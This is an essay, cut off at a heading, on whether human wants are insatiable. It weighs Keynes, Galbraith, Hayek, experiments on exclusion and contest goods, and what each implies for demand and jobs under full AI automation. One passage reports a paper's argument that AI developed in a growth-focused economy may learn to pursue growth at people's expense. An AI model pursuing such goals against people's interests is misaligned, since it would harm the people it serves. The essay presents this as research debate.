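# Is Human Demand Insatiable, and What Does the Evidence Imply for AI Forecasts?

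## What it means to call wants insatiable

Economists who call human wants insatiable mean that people will always want something more, however much they get. Standard models of consumer choice contain some version of this assumption. Doubters have long included the British economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that people would one day have enough and work far less. The dispute now matters in practice because progress in AI has led forecasters to take seriously a future in which machines can do every task that people can. If machines could produce many times what the world produces today, it is unclear whether people would want the output or hire anyone to help make it.

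In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas asks who will buy the extra output if AI automates most labor and workers' share of income collapses. In that scenario, people may want the goods but be unable to pay for them. If people instead ran out of wants, goods would go unsold even to those who could afford them. Knowing whether wants are insatiable also doesn't settle what happens to jobs. People might want ever more and buy all of it from machines. Or they might tire of what machines make and spend the rest of their money in what Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls the relational sector, where human involvement is part of what the customer pays for.

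### The basic terms

In economics, utility is the benefit a person gets from consumption, and marginal utility is the extra benefit from one more unit of a good or of money. A hungry person gets a lot from the first slice of pizza, less from the third and nothing from the eighth. By then the person has reached satiation, the point at which more of a good adds no benefit. Economists also use the word for all goods at once, in which case it describes someone who has no use for more money. Nonsatiation is the assumption that a person always prefers more of at least one good to less. Someone who wants no more pizza but would like a better sofa still fits this assumption.

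Bounded utility is benefit that keeps rising with consumption but never passes a fixed ceiling. A music lover may welcome a ten-thousandth album, even though all later albums together will add less than the first dozen did. Such a person always gains from having more, which satisfies nonsatiation in the strict sense, but soon has very little left to gain. Much of the argument about insatiable wants concerns this case because in practice it looks much like having enough.

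Income elasticity is the percentage change in demand for a good when income rises by 1 percent. If a family's income rises by 10 percent and it buys 2 percent more food and 15 percent more travel, its income elasticity is 0.2 for food and 1.5 for travel. Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity of a good bought when its price changes by 1 percent. Many people would fly more often if air fares halved, but hardly anyone would buy more table salt if its price did. Price elasticity directly affects employment. If a machine lets one baker do the work of two, the bakery needs as many bakers as before only if its customers buy twice as much bread.

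Real GDP is a country's total output adjusted for price changes, and most of it is consumption. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) explains that real consumption growth is calculated by averaging the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by the good's share of spending. If a town spends 80 percent of its money on bread and 20 percent on haircuts, and bread output grows by 5 percent and haircuts by 1 percent, real consumption grows by 4.2 percent.

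The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers. FRED's *Business Sector* data series defines it as labor compensation divided by output in current dollars. If a café has $100 left after buying its beans and milk, and pays its staff $53 of that, its labor share is 53 percent. The American labor share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The series began in 1947, the news site GDN Online reported. Pay can rise while the labor share falls. If the café's income doubles to $200 and its wage bill rises to $70, the staff earn more but their share drops to 35 percent.

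### One good, every existing good, every possible good

The claim that people can have enough may refer to a single good, all the goods that now exist, or all the goods that could ever exist. Each version is much stronger than the one before it.

Almost no one disputes that people can get enough of a single good. Adam Smith observed in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776, "Of the Produce of Land Which Sometimes Does, and Sometimes Does Not, Afford Rent") that a rich man eats no more food than his poor neighbor, because "the narrow capacity of the human stomach" limits the desire. Smith thought the desire for fine buildings, dress and furniture had no such limit. He also noted that the rich man's food may be much better and take more labor to prepare. Someone who wants no more calories can therefore still spend more on dinner.

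The claim about all existing goods is harder to judge. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell imagines that everyone owns warehouses full of luxury cars, clothes, appliances and fresh food, with robots that cook better than the best chefs. Anyone who likes concerts even a little, he argues, would then prefer one concert ticket to yet another doubling of everything else. This thought experiment is persuasive, but it isn't a measurement. It also supports only a narrower claim, because concerts already exist, so the owner of the warehouses has had enough of manufactured things but still wants something on the market. Trammell names other purchases that some people might never get enough of, such as philanthropy and extra years of life.

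A person with enough of everything now on sale might still want something not yet invented. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, a recorded talk, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is the horse. Its economists would probably find that utility rises with the number of horses toward a ceiling. Yet a middle-class person in a rich country today seems better off than someone with any number of horses and nothing else. Because owning a million horses might feel splendid only for making the owner a Genghis Khan, Trammell gives everyone in the society a million. Economists call a good positional when people value it for how much they have compared with others, and a fair test of satiation has to exclude that value. The comparison still rests on intuition, since nobody can try both lives side by side, and spending records can't confirm it because they cover only goods that exist.

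### Wanting, buying and being better off

In arguments about demand, people often confuse what consumers want, what they buy and what does them good. Smith separated wanting from buying in *Of the Natural and Market Price of Commodities*, another chapter of the same book. He wrote that a very poor man might like to have a coach and six horses, and in some sense has a demand for one, but it is not an "effectual demand" because he cannot pay what it costs to bring the coach to market. Imas's question about who will buy the output of an automated economy concerns effectual demand, since people in such an economy could have endless wants but too little money to buy what it produces.

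People can also keep buying more without becoming much better off. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones 2026), a set of preliminary slides, describes an economy that produces only food, where output grows 5 percent a year and the utility from eating is bounded. Real GDP keeps doubling about every fourteen years, while well-being levels off at its upper limit. If someone in this economy invents the string quartet, people become better off, but real GDP eventually ends up lower than it would have been. Real GDP tracks people's preferences reliably only if everyone has the same tastes and those tastes are homothetic, meaning that rich and poor divide their budgets among goods in the same proportions. They don't, since, as Trammell points out, a starving person spends a larger share of their budget on basic calories than Elon Musk does. People can also become better off without buying anything,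 as when the weather improves.

The evidence has to match the claim. Surveys that ask how much money people would like are evidence about wanting. Household budgets and the spending of lottery winners are evidence about buying, and studies of life satisfaction are evidence about being better off. The rich could keep buying more even after their happiness levels off, so we can't infer a change in spending from a change in happiness, or the reverse.

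### Two formulas for diminishing returns

A simple calculation shows how much the shape of the utility function can matter. Let *c* be a person's yearly consumption in units of $20,000. One common formula sets utility equal to the natural logarithm of *c*, which has no upper limit. Forethought uses a bounded alternative, 1 − e^(−c), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. In the table, consumption doubles four times, from $20,000 to $320,000.

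| Consumption (*c*) | Logarithmic utility | Gain from the last doubling | Bounded utility | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | – | 0.632 | – |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.865 | 0.233 |
| 4 | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0.982 | 0.117 |
| 8 | 2.079 | 0.693 | 0.9997 | 0.018 |
| 16 | 2.773 | 0.693 | 0.9999999 | 0.0003 |

With logarithmic utility, every doubling adds the same utility, whether it takes a person from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $20 million to $40 million. With the bounded formula, the fourth doubling adds about a seven-hundredth as much as the first, and all later doublings together add less than a millionth of a unit.

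Marginal utility diminishes under both formulas. The second, third and fourth units add 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 under the logarithm, and 0.23, 0.09 and 0.03 under the bounded formula. Evidence that an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one therefore fits either formula and does not by itself prove satiation. A ceiling, if there is one, also need not be close. If the unit were $1 million instead of $20,000, the bounded curve would go flat at around $8 million a year, far above what almost anyone now consumes.

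If consumption were a single good and people only chose between guaranteed amounts of it, nobody could tell the two formulas apart, because under both a person always picks the larger amount. Choices involving gambles would reveal a difference. Suppose someone has 4 units and can toss a fair coin that would leave them with 2 units on heads and a billion on tails, and they pick whichever option has the higher average utility. They would accept the toss under the logarithmic formula but decline it under the bounded one, where the toss has an average utility of 0.93 and keeping the 4 units has a utility of 0.98.

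The shape of utility also affects how people divide their budgets. Shoppers shift their money between two goods until prices are in proportion to marginal utilities. If the benefits of the two goods add up, and one good grows plentiful while the quantity of the other stays fixed, spending on the plentiful good relative to the fixed one is proportional to the plentiful good's quantity times its marginal utility. Under the logarithm, that product never changes, because marginal utility halves each time the quantity doubles. Forethought calls this the edge case. Under the bounded formula, the product falls from 0.37 at one unit to 0.07 at four and 0.003 at eight, so the plentiful good ends up with almost none of the budget. Where people spent their money would therefore depend on the shape of utility if machines made one kind of good abundant and left another scarce.

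### What economists need from nonsatiation

The assumption in textbook economics is weaker than the word "insatiable" suggests. Levin and Milgrom (2004), in their lecture notes *Consumer Theory*, use a version called local nonsatiation, which means that arbitrarily close to any bundle of goods there is another bundle the person would prefer. From this they derive Walras' law, which holds that consumers spend their whole budget. If a shopper's favorite affordable bundle left some money unspent, every bundle close enough to it would be affordable too. The shopper would prefer one of those, so the original bundle could not have been the favorite. Jehle (2002), in *Question about local non satiation*, a reply on a course forum, explained that the axiom is meant to be a requirement "as weak as possible" that puts the chosen bundle on the budget line rather than inside it.

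A household can spend its whole budget and still save. *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (Arrow and Debreu, 1954), the classic proof that a set of prices can balance supply and demand in every market at once, treats the same good at two dates as two goods, so a household that saves is buying things for later. It also treats labor as something a person supplies out of a limited day. Someone who stops working on Fridays keeps time they could have sold, which is consistent with always preferring more. A society could therefore adopt Keynes's short working week without violating nonsatiation.

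Arrow and Debreu also require that prices are never negative and not all zero. A single good can be free when there is more of it than people want. In Trammell's example, anyone can open *The Canterbury Tales* online in as many browser windows as they like. Nonsatiation rules out a world in which everything is free, because a person who always prefers some other bundle would then never settle on one.

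Forecasters can draw only limited conclusions from Arrow and Debreu's 1954 paper. Arrow and Debreu note that they could weaken their assumption of "no point of saturation" to cover only the consumption that present technology and resources allow, so their theorem can hold even if people would have enough at a hundred times today's output. Their list of goods is also finite and fixed, which leaves out goods invented later. Nor does the theorem guarantee jobs. To prove that an equilibrium exists, they assume that each person owns or can do something that commands a positive price. They call their first version of this assumption "clearly unrealistic" and then use a weaker one, in which everyone can supply some type of labor that is useful in making goods people desire. Customers wanting more would not by itself ensure that this stays true under full automation.

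The nonsatiation axiom describes what people prefer and doesn't imply that having more makes them happier. Utility numbers record the order in which a person ranks bundles, and Levin and Milgrom show that they contain little else. If we subtract a constant from any utility function and cube the result, the new function predicts exactly the same choices, but with a suitable constant, its marginal utility of wealth is zero at a point where the original's was positive. In *Doomed to Consume?*, Pettini and Musikanski (2022) call nonsatiation a myth and criticize scholars and policymakers for assuming that people want more because more raises their well-being. That criticism is fair against anyone who reads the axiom that way, but it doesn't apply to the axiom as Levin and Milgrom use it. A chain smoker who always prefers another cigarette satisfies their axiom, whether or not smoking improves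 the smoker's well-being.

Writers take three positions on whether human wants are insatiable. Some hold that people will always want something more, however much they already have. Others hold that people can reach a point of having enough, after which further output adds little or nothing they value. A third group holds that each particular want has a limit, but that invention keeps adding new ones.

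## The case that wants have no limit

People who think wants are endless mostly argue from history. For two centuries machines have let workers produce more, and people have kept finding new things to buy and new work to do. Others argue that if people want more than their neighbors have, making everyone richer can't satisfy them.

### New spending and new work

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested billions in AI, makes the boldest version of the historical argument. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) attacks the "lump of labor" fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that the more machines do, the less remains for people. He argues that machines make goods cheaper, so customers have money left for other things, and firms hire people to make those. If a family's grocery bill falls from $800 a month to $500,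 it has $300 for restaurant meals and piano lessons, and someone has to cook and teach. Andreessen thinks this cycle never stops because, in a line he credits to the economist Milton Friedman, "Human wants and needs are endless."

Andreessen applies the same reasoning to full automation. If AI replaced all existing labor, he writes, prices would fall to almost nothing, demand for new things would explode, and entrepreneurs would hire as many people and as much AI as they could. If AI then took over the new work too, the cycle would repeat. His later *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* describes entrepreneurs "deploying unlimited numbers of people and machines" to meet endless wants (quoted in Gizmodo). He hasn't always relied on the premise that wants are endless. In March 2023, he argued that AI wouldn't take people's jobs because technology isn't allowed to disrupt much of the economy (Mollman,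 2023). That restriction would protect jobs even if wants were limited.

His colleague David George has since pointed out, in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* (2026), that the share of American workers in farming fell from about a third in the early twentieth century to about 2 percent in 2017. Farm output almost tripled over that period, and later generations found work in factories, offices and hospitals. He also writes that the country lost about 1 million bookkeepers after the spreadsheet arrived and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. Travel agencies employ about half as many people as in 2000, but their employees' average weekly pay has risen from 87 to 99 percent of the average for all workers.

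Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has used a related argument. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history,’* reported that Amodei cited the Jevons paradox in May 2026 while announcing AI tools for Wall Street. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that using coal more efficiently would lead people to use more of it. Amodei is not an optimist about jobs, however. A Carnegie Endowment paper lists him among "the alarmed" in the debate over AI and work, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft.

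The Jevons paradox is also a weaker claim than that wants are endless, because it requires only that price elasticity be high enough over some range of prices. A law firm's clients might order three times as many contracts if the price halved, but order no more if it halved again because they already had all they could use.

The labor economist David Autor makes the historical case most carefully. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), he observes that the share of Americans in paid work rose over the twentieth century, even as farming's share of employment fell from 41 percent to 2 percent. He infers that household consumption has largely kept pace with household income. He also calculates that an average American worker in 2015 could match the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. The average worker earned $633 in 1915, or about $14,700 in 2015 dollars, and the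 average wage in 2015 was $858 a week. Autor writes that most people wouldn't accept a 1915 income in exchange for working that little, which suggests that the amount they want to consume has risen with their productivity.

Americans work fewer hours than they did in 1915, but Autor doesn't think this means they are closer to having enough, since they spend much of their free time shopping, traveling and eating out. His estimate that 17 weeks of work a year would now earn a 1915 income is less conclusive than it looks, because few employers offer a third of a year's work for a third of the pay, and because someone living on that income today would have to pay for housing and health care at modern prices and standards. But it does show that people have used most of their gains to consume more rather than work less.

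This record is strong evidence against a fixed amount of work, but weaker evidence that wants are endless. Much of the new spending went to goods that didn't exist in 1915, so the record is equally consistent with each want having a limit and invention creating new wants. George concedes in a footnote that demand for some things runs out, since one person can use only so many smartphones and a household probably doesn't need a third car. But he thinks demand for "cognition" is far from its limit because robotics, space and biotech still need so much of it.

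Past job growth also doesn't show who will do the work in future. Autor argues that jobs survived because machines did some tasks and made the remaining human ones more valuable. The number of American bank tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, even though banks had about 400,000 cash machines by then. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, helped by deregulation, and tellers spent more of their time selling loans and credit cards. Under full automation, machines could sell the loans too. The entrepreneurs Andreessen describes would still want to meet the new demand, but he doesn't explain why they would hire people if machines were cheaper.

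Autor himself writes that no economic law guarantees that every adult can earn a living from work. If machines made labor unnecessary, he argues, society would have vast wealth but a serious problem deciding who owned it. The economist Anton Korinek, whom Lichtenberg quotes, expects successful artificial general intelligence to make labor "optional for the economy." Both can hold these views without assuming that the amount of work is fixed.

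### Wanting more than others have

Rivalry could keep wants growing even without new products. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen argued that people accumulate goods largely to outdo one another, so no general rise in wealth could satisfy them. Even Keynes, who expected people to have enough of most things, thought the desire to feel superior to others might be insatiable.

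Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). A country cottage is less secluded once other people build cottages nearby, and a degree gives job applicants less of an edge once most of them have one. Robert Frank, in *The Demand for Unobservable and Other Nonpositional Goods* (1985), argued that comparisons with others lead families to spend more on things others can see, and less on things like savings, than they would if they could all agree to cut back.

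Showing off may be only part of the motive. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, note that a fake diamond can look just like a real one. A buyer who only wanted to impress people could wear the fake and spend the savings on something else. They propose that people also enjoy, in private, having something that others want and can't get. In their model, what a person will pay for a good is

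*v* + *α* × (the excluded person's value − *v*),

where *v* is the value the person places on the good itself and *α* measures the taste for superiority. The second term is zero if nobody excluded wants the good more than the buyer does. If several people are excluded, the one who wants it most counts. Suppose *α* is 0.5 and someone values a T-shirt at $4. If a person who values it at $10 can't buy one, the first person will pay $7.

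Imas and Madarász ran four experiments. In the first, 118 people from a university pool sat in groups of four, six or eight and wrote down the most they would pay for a custom T-shirt, using $15 they had just earned. The experimenter then drew a random price, and everyone who had bid more bought a shirt at that price, so people did best by bidding what the shirt was worth to them. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die in front of everyone to bar one, two or three people from bidding. The median bid of those who remained was $5, compared with $2.50 in sessions without exclusion. The average bid was nearly 50 percent higher.

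The second experiment, with 274 people, used an auction for a single shirt. When the experimenter randomly barred two people from a group of six, the other four bid nearly 60 percent more on average than people in groups where all six could bid, although facing fewer rivals should have lowered their bids. Bids were much closer to normal when the experimenter barred the people who wanted the shirt least. This fits the model, but the difference between the two kinds of exclusion was statistically clear in only one of the three group sizes.

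The other two experiments took place anonymously online, so nobody could see who had missed out. Both used a print of a painting by one of the researchers. In one, 446 people said what they would pay if coin flips might bar one, two or three others from buying. Among those who knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did, average bids rose from $3.67 with one person at risk of being barred to $4.35 with three. Of the people in this group whom the researchers could classify, 51 percent bid more as the number at risk grew, 29 percent didn't change their bids, and 20 percent bid less. Bids didn't rise among those who knew that the others wanted the print no more than they did. In the last experiment, the median bid among 100 people was $4 if everyone could buy and $6 if only 60 could.

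In *What will be scarce?*, Imas writes that people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a thing when others were excluded from having it. The median bid for the T-shirt did roughly double, but most of the other increases were 50 percent or less. Imas also argues that this kind of desire is hard to satisfy because it is comparative, and that richer people will keep spending on it. The experiments show that many people value a thing more when others have to go without it. They don't test whether the desire lasts as people grow rich, since participants were spending at most $15 on a shirt or a print.

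### Contests with no finish line

Even if rivalry never ends, it may not lead anyone to produce more. Only a tenth of people can be in the richest tenth, however rich everyone becomes. If a town has ten apartments with a sea view and every family's income doubles, families will bid up the rents, perhaps to double, but still only ten of them will have the view. Spending on the apartments will have doubled, but this adds nothing to real GDP, which adjusts for the higher rents. Rivalry can even reward sellers for turning customers away. Imas and Madarász calculate that in the last of the print experiments, a seller who paid at least $2 to supply each print would have earned more by shutting out 40 of the 100 customers.

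Some rivalries do use up output, though. In Forethought's essay on labor as a luxury, Trammell describes "contest goods", which people, firms or governments value for how much they have relative to others. His examples include weapons, cybersecurity, lawyers, marketing and beauty products. Unlike sea views, the economy can produce more of these goods. An army with a thousand drones may feel safe until its neighbor has two thousand, which gives it a reason to order more.

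Whether such contests absorb a growing part of the economy depends on how quickly an extra unit loses value as everyone gets more. Suppose two soda companies run 100 ads each, and each cares about its share of all the ads. One more ad raises a company's share by about a quarter of a percentage point. If both run 200, one more raises it by half as much, so an ad is worth half what it was. But there are twice as many ads, so total spending on them stays the same. Trammell considers this a natural central case.

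When something gets cheaper and people buy more of it, total spending on it falls if doubling the quantity cuts the value of an extra unit by more than half. In a lawsuit, for example, once both sides have spent enough on lawyers, the strength of the evidence may mostly decide the result, and another lawyer adds almost nothing. Spending rises if the value drops by less than half, which could happen in war. When forces are small, luck sometimes lets the weaker side win. If they become so large that the bigger one almost always wins, one more drone could still be decisive between two equal armies, however many they already have.

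The table gives an example of each case. At first, 100 units sell for $1 each, so buyers spend $100. Supply then doubles to 200, while the value of everything else people buy stays the same.

| Contest | Price per unit after supply doubles | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing, if only the share of ads matters | $0.50 | $100 |
| Lawsuits, if the evidence mostly decides | $0.30 | $60 |
| War, if the larger force almost always wins | $1.00 | $200 |

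So rivalry can create unlimited demand for output, but only in contests like the last one. Trammell derives the three cases by reasoning and doesn't estimate which real industries fit them. Rivals can also agree to stop, as governments do when they sign arms-control treaties. And if both sides double their arsenals, neither is safer, so buying more in a contest needn't make anyone better off. It needn't create jobs either if machines can supply these goods, as Trammell assumes. He lists the goods among his reasons for expecting the labor share to fall.

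The very rich may compete for status through wealth rather than consumption. Trammell notes that people also win status by owning productive things, such as sports teams, newspapers and rocket companies, or by ranking high on a list of the wealthiest people. He expects wealth to concentrate over time among those who prefer to compete this way, because they invest their money instead of spending it. Their desire for capital might have no limit, but satisfying it would require no workers once machines could build capital without human help.

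## The case that wants can be satisfied

Keynes thought that most human wants, apart from the desire to outdo other people, had a limit, and that people in rich countries were closer to it than they realized. Later writers reached the same conclusion for different reasons. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in the 1950s that businesses create many of the wants they serve. Some economists now argue that societies should decide how much is enough before AI lets them produce far more.

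### Keynes's prediction

*Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), which Keynes published as the Great Depression was setting in, argued that the slump hid a much longer rise in living standards. Keynes wrote that they had hardly changed in the four thousand years before 1700 but had since risen about fourfold in Europe and the United States. If the world's stock of buildings and machines grew by 2 percent a year, he calculated, it would be 50 percent larger in twenty years and seven and a half times as large in a hundred (the exact figure is 7.2). Technical efficiency was improving by more than 1 percent a year in Europe, and American factory output per head had risen 40 percent between 1919 and 1925.

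From this he predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, which requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. He didn't show how he combined his figures. Efficiency gains of 1 percent a year would by themselves raise output only 2.7 times in a century, so he was counting on faster invention or more machines per worker for the rest.

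Keynes divided needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs whatever others have, and relative needs only if meeting them makes them feel superior. A family wants a warm house even if everyone on the street has one, but it can't keep the grandest house on the street if a neighbor builds a grander one. Keynes granted that relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living. He thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, in the sense that they would rather give their remaining energy to "non-economic purposes." This is weaker than claiming that people will stop wanting more, since someone who would rather have a free afternoon than work for a better sofa may still want the sofa.

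Keynes's fifteen-hour week was a guess about how much work people would need to feel content. He thought the habit of working was so old that everyone would want to do a little, and he suggested sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts. He thought most of the idle rich of his day had failed to find a good use for their time, and he feared that society would suffer a "nervous breakdown" when everyone had the same problem.

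He also did not explain how shorter hours fitted with his income prediction. If people produced eight times as much per hour but cut their working week from 45 hours to 15, they would have less than three times as much to spend.

He thought the pace of progress would depend on controlling population, avoiding wars and civil conflict, leaving scientific matters to science, and saving enough to build up capital. He expected the saving to happen easily if the other three conditions were met.

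Keynes didn't estimate how much of people's spending goes on relative needs. If the share is large, satisfying every absolute need would still leave plenty of demand. He expected morals to change once society no longer needed people to pile up wealth. He thought society would then treat the love of money for its own sake as a kind of mental illness. Some people would go on chasing wealth, but nobody else would have to admire them for it.

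### Did incomes grow as he expected?

The income half of the prediction has held up well. In Pecchi and Piga's collection *Revisiting Keynes* (2008), Gary Becker and Luis Rayo put British and American incomes at four to five times their 1930 level. Both countries had therefore reached the bottom of Keynes's range more than twenty years early. Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren—90 Years Later*, describes the rich countries as "more than four to eight times richer" than in 1930, measured by real GDP per head.

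The top of the range looks harder to reach, at least for Britain. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that British GDP per head, adjusted for inflation, grew 1.9 percent a year between 1930 and 2001, reaching 3.7 times its 1930 level. It would have had to grow 2.7 percent a year from then on to reach eight times the 1930 level by 2030.

Fabrizio Zilibotti, another contributor to *Revisiting Keynes*, calculates a much higher figure. He finds that income per head grew by an average of 2.9 percent a year across 127 countries between 1950 and 2000, a rate that would make people 17 times richer in a century. But he weights each country's growth rate by its population, so rapid growth in a poor, populous country like China raises the average a lot. The average income of the whole group grew by 2.2 percent a year, close to the top of Keynes's range. Keynes's prediction also applied only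 to countries that were already rich.

Incomes rose this much even though the Second World War broke out nine years after Keynes wrote and the world's population grew from about 1.5 billion to more than 6 billion in less than a century. Growth didn't fall short of his forecast, so a shortfall can't be the reason if people in rich countries still don't feel they have enough.

It may be partly because of who got the money. Robert Solow, whose work shaped modern growth theory, calls Keynes's lack of interest in distribution "a serious flaw," as Pecchi and Piga report. He argues that if machines can easily replace workers, profits will take a growing share of income. In an economy run almost entirely by robots, he says, people could live only by owning capital. Average income could then rise eightfold while someone with only their labor to sell still lacked the basics.

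### Why people didn't stop at enough

People in rich countries still work far more than the fifteen hours a week Keynes predicted. Becker and Rayo think he overlooked the cost of free time. A lawyer whose pay doubles from $50 to $100 an hour can afford more afternoons off, but a four-hour afternoon costs her $400 in lost pay instead of $200. They argue that Keynes drew the wrong lesson from the English gentlemen he knew. These men lived on land and investments, so growing richer didn't make their leisure more expensive.

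Becker and Rayo add that citizens of Gulf states who live on oil money are said to work only three or four hours a day. This is hearsay, but if true, it supports Keynes's view as much as his critics', because it suggests that people with large unearned incomes may choose something close to his three-hour day. If AI moved income from wages to dividends or public payments, many more people would be in that position.

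Long hours may also be weak evidence of how many goods people want, because a person who would keep working without pay could have all the possessions they want. Richard Freeman, in the same collection, points out that many people go to work for reasons other than money, including companionship. He writes that between 40 and 60 percent of American workers have dated someone from their office.

A more damaging objection is that even the needs Keynes would have called absolute may keep growing. Becker and Rayo argue that people judge what they consume against what they had before and what their peers have, much as the eye judges brightness by contrast, so each improvement soon becomes the new normal. They also expect demand for medical care to rise without limit, because people will always want longer and healthier lives. Robert Frank makes a related point about quality, noting that a car that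 seemed fast in 1950 seems slow today, and that a driver can want a faster one without wanting to outdo the neighbors. Such wants depend on what other people have, but they don't fit Keynes's description of relative needs as a desire for superiority.

These arguments make it doubtful that people will stop wanting more. But if everyone's standards rise as fast as their possessions grow, people could keep buying without becoming more satisfied.

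Some economists defend Keynes on timing. Bibow notes that Keynes expected people to need some work "for many ages to come," and argues that he never forecast a fifteen-hour week as the norm by 2030. This reading is fair, since Keynes warned that the love of money would have to remain useful for at least another hundred years, but it makes the prediction much harder to test. Zilibotti suggests that enjoying free time takes practice, as enjoying classical music does, and that people may be learning too slowly. He sees little sign so far that they are learning, and cites the spread of obesity as evidence that people still care more about the quantity of what they consume than its quality.

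### Wants that producers create

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), Galbraith argued that people buy the most important things first, so what they buy later ought to matter less. Economists, he said, had protected themselves from this obvious conclusion. They accept that marginal utility diminishes for a single good, but they refuse to compare what someone gained from a dry roof when poor with what the same person gains from cable television when rich, on the grounds that the person has changed. Galbraith thought this refusal absurd, though he admitted that nobody could prove it wrong.

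Galbraith therefore argued instead that a want can't justify production if producers create the want and then satisfy it. He compared this to a man whom demons torment each morning with a craving for silk shirts or orange squash. Finding him the shirts would be kind, unless he had bred the demons himself and every new shirt stirred them up further. Galbraith called the creation of wants by production the dependence effect. It works passively when people see what their neighbors own and want it too, and actively through advertising. He noted that a hungry man doesn't need an advertisement to tell him he wants food. American firms spent about $110 billion on advertising in 1987, according to a later edition of the book.

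Galbraith concluded that people might be no better off at a higher level of production than at a lower one, but he didn't claim that they would stop wanting or buying things. He compared the economy to a squirrel running in a wheel, which turns faster the harder the squirrel runs, so his argument gives no reason to expect sales to level off. Murray Rothbard's reply, in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, partly misses this. Rothbard predicted that almost nobody would turn down a few thousand dollars of extra income. That is probably true, but Galbraith could agree, since he was disputing how much good the money would do.

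Friedrich Hayek gave a better answer in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He agreed that people learn most of their wants from others, and thought the only innate ones are probably food, shelter and sex. But he argued that this doesn't make learned wants unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before someone wrote them, and schools teach children to enjoy literature, yet few people would call Jane Austen's books worthless for that reason. Hayek made the same complaint about Keynes, who divided needs into those people would feel whatever others had and those that come from a desire for superiority. Most of what makes up civilized life fits neither class.

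Hayek also denied that producers can decide what people want, because each firm's rivals are also trying to influence buyers, who listen to their friends at least as much. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if producers could determine wants. How much advertising changes what people want therefore matters, but neither man settled that question with evidence.

Even if Hayek is right about novels, some created wants may do people little good. A child who learns to love reading gains a new pleasure. But if an advertisement makes someone ashamed of a good phone, replacing it may only relieve the shame. Buying books and replacing the phone both add to GDP, and sales figures don't show which kind of purchase is more common.

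### Deciding what is enough

In *How Much Is Enough?* (2012), Robert Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer, and his son Edward, a philosopher, argue that Keynes was wrong to expect wants to reach a limit on their own. People naturally compare themselves with others, and in the Skidelskys' view capitalism intensifies the habit. They ask instead what money is for, and answer with seven basic goods: health, security, respect, friendship, leisure, harmony with nature, and "personality" (roughly, the freedom to shape one's own life). People have enough when they have what these goods require. To help people stop there, the Skidelskys favor a basic income, a progressive tax on consumption and curbs on advertising.

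Pettini and Musikanski cite a similar list by the economist Manfred Max-Neef, who named nine human needs, among them affection, understanding and freedom, and rejected the common belief that needs are infinite. But a short list of needs doesn't limit spending. One person may satisfy a need for understanding with a library card and another with a doctorate, and people could spend any amount on health alone if Becker and Rayo are right about medicine.

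Post-growth economists, who think rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth, have begun to apply these ideas to AI. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that advanced AI will be more dangerous if companies develop it in an economy devoted to endless growth, because the systems may learn to pursue growth at people's expense. They would replace maximizing with "satisficing," which means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any goal to an extreme. For example, a government might ask AI to help keep every home warm and get every patient treated within a fixed limit on emissions, instead of asking it to raise GDP. They also suggest capping the energy that data centers use. They propose testing AI scenarios in ecological models of the economy, but so far only argument supports the claim that a post-growth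 economy would make AI safer.

O'Neill and colleagues cite Keynes but don't share his expectation that people will lose interest in having more. They expect people to respond to greater efficiency by consuming more, and they fear that very cheap goods would tempt people to look for meaning in consumption. Their remedy is "collective self-limitation," in which communities discuss and vote on what is enough. A forecaster therefore can't treat their work as evidence that demand will level off without government-enforced limits.

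They also worry, as Keynes did, about what people would do all day. They compared 417 occupations and found that, according to 2013 estimates, the jobs easiest to automate tended to be the least satisfying. In the 2023 estimates, that pattern weakened or even reversed. They would keep AI away from work that people enjoy, and would rather guarantee jobs in areas such as mental health care and environmental restoration than pay everyone a basic income.

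Hayek accused Galbraith of using the supposed unimportance of private wants to justify forcing people to spend their income on purposes Galbraith approved of. The same objection applies to collective limits. A majority satisfied with today's medicine could vote for an energy cap that slowed the search for a drug a few patients badly wanted. O'Neill and colleagues would leave such decisions to public deliberation and direct votes, but these would settle the policy without changing what the patients want.

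## The case that each want is limited but invention adds new ones

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the English economist Alfred Marshall wrote that there is "an endless variety" of wants but "a limit to each separate want." He called this the law of satiable wants, or of diminishing utility, treating the two as equivalent. But he also wrote that every addition to a person's stock of a thing increases their total benefit from it, by smaller and smaller amounts, which describes diminishing utility rather than satiation.

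Marshall thought that progress multiplies people's wants along with the means of meeting them. People come to want better versions of what they already use, more choice, and things they didn't want before. This reading of history is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will invent new goods fast enough to keep up with rising output.

### Would a market invent enough?

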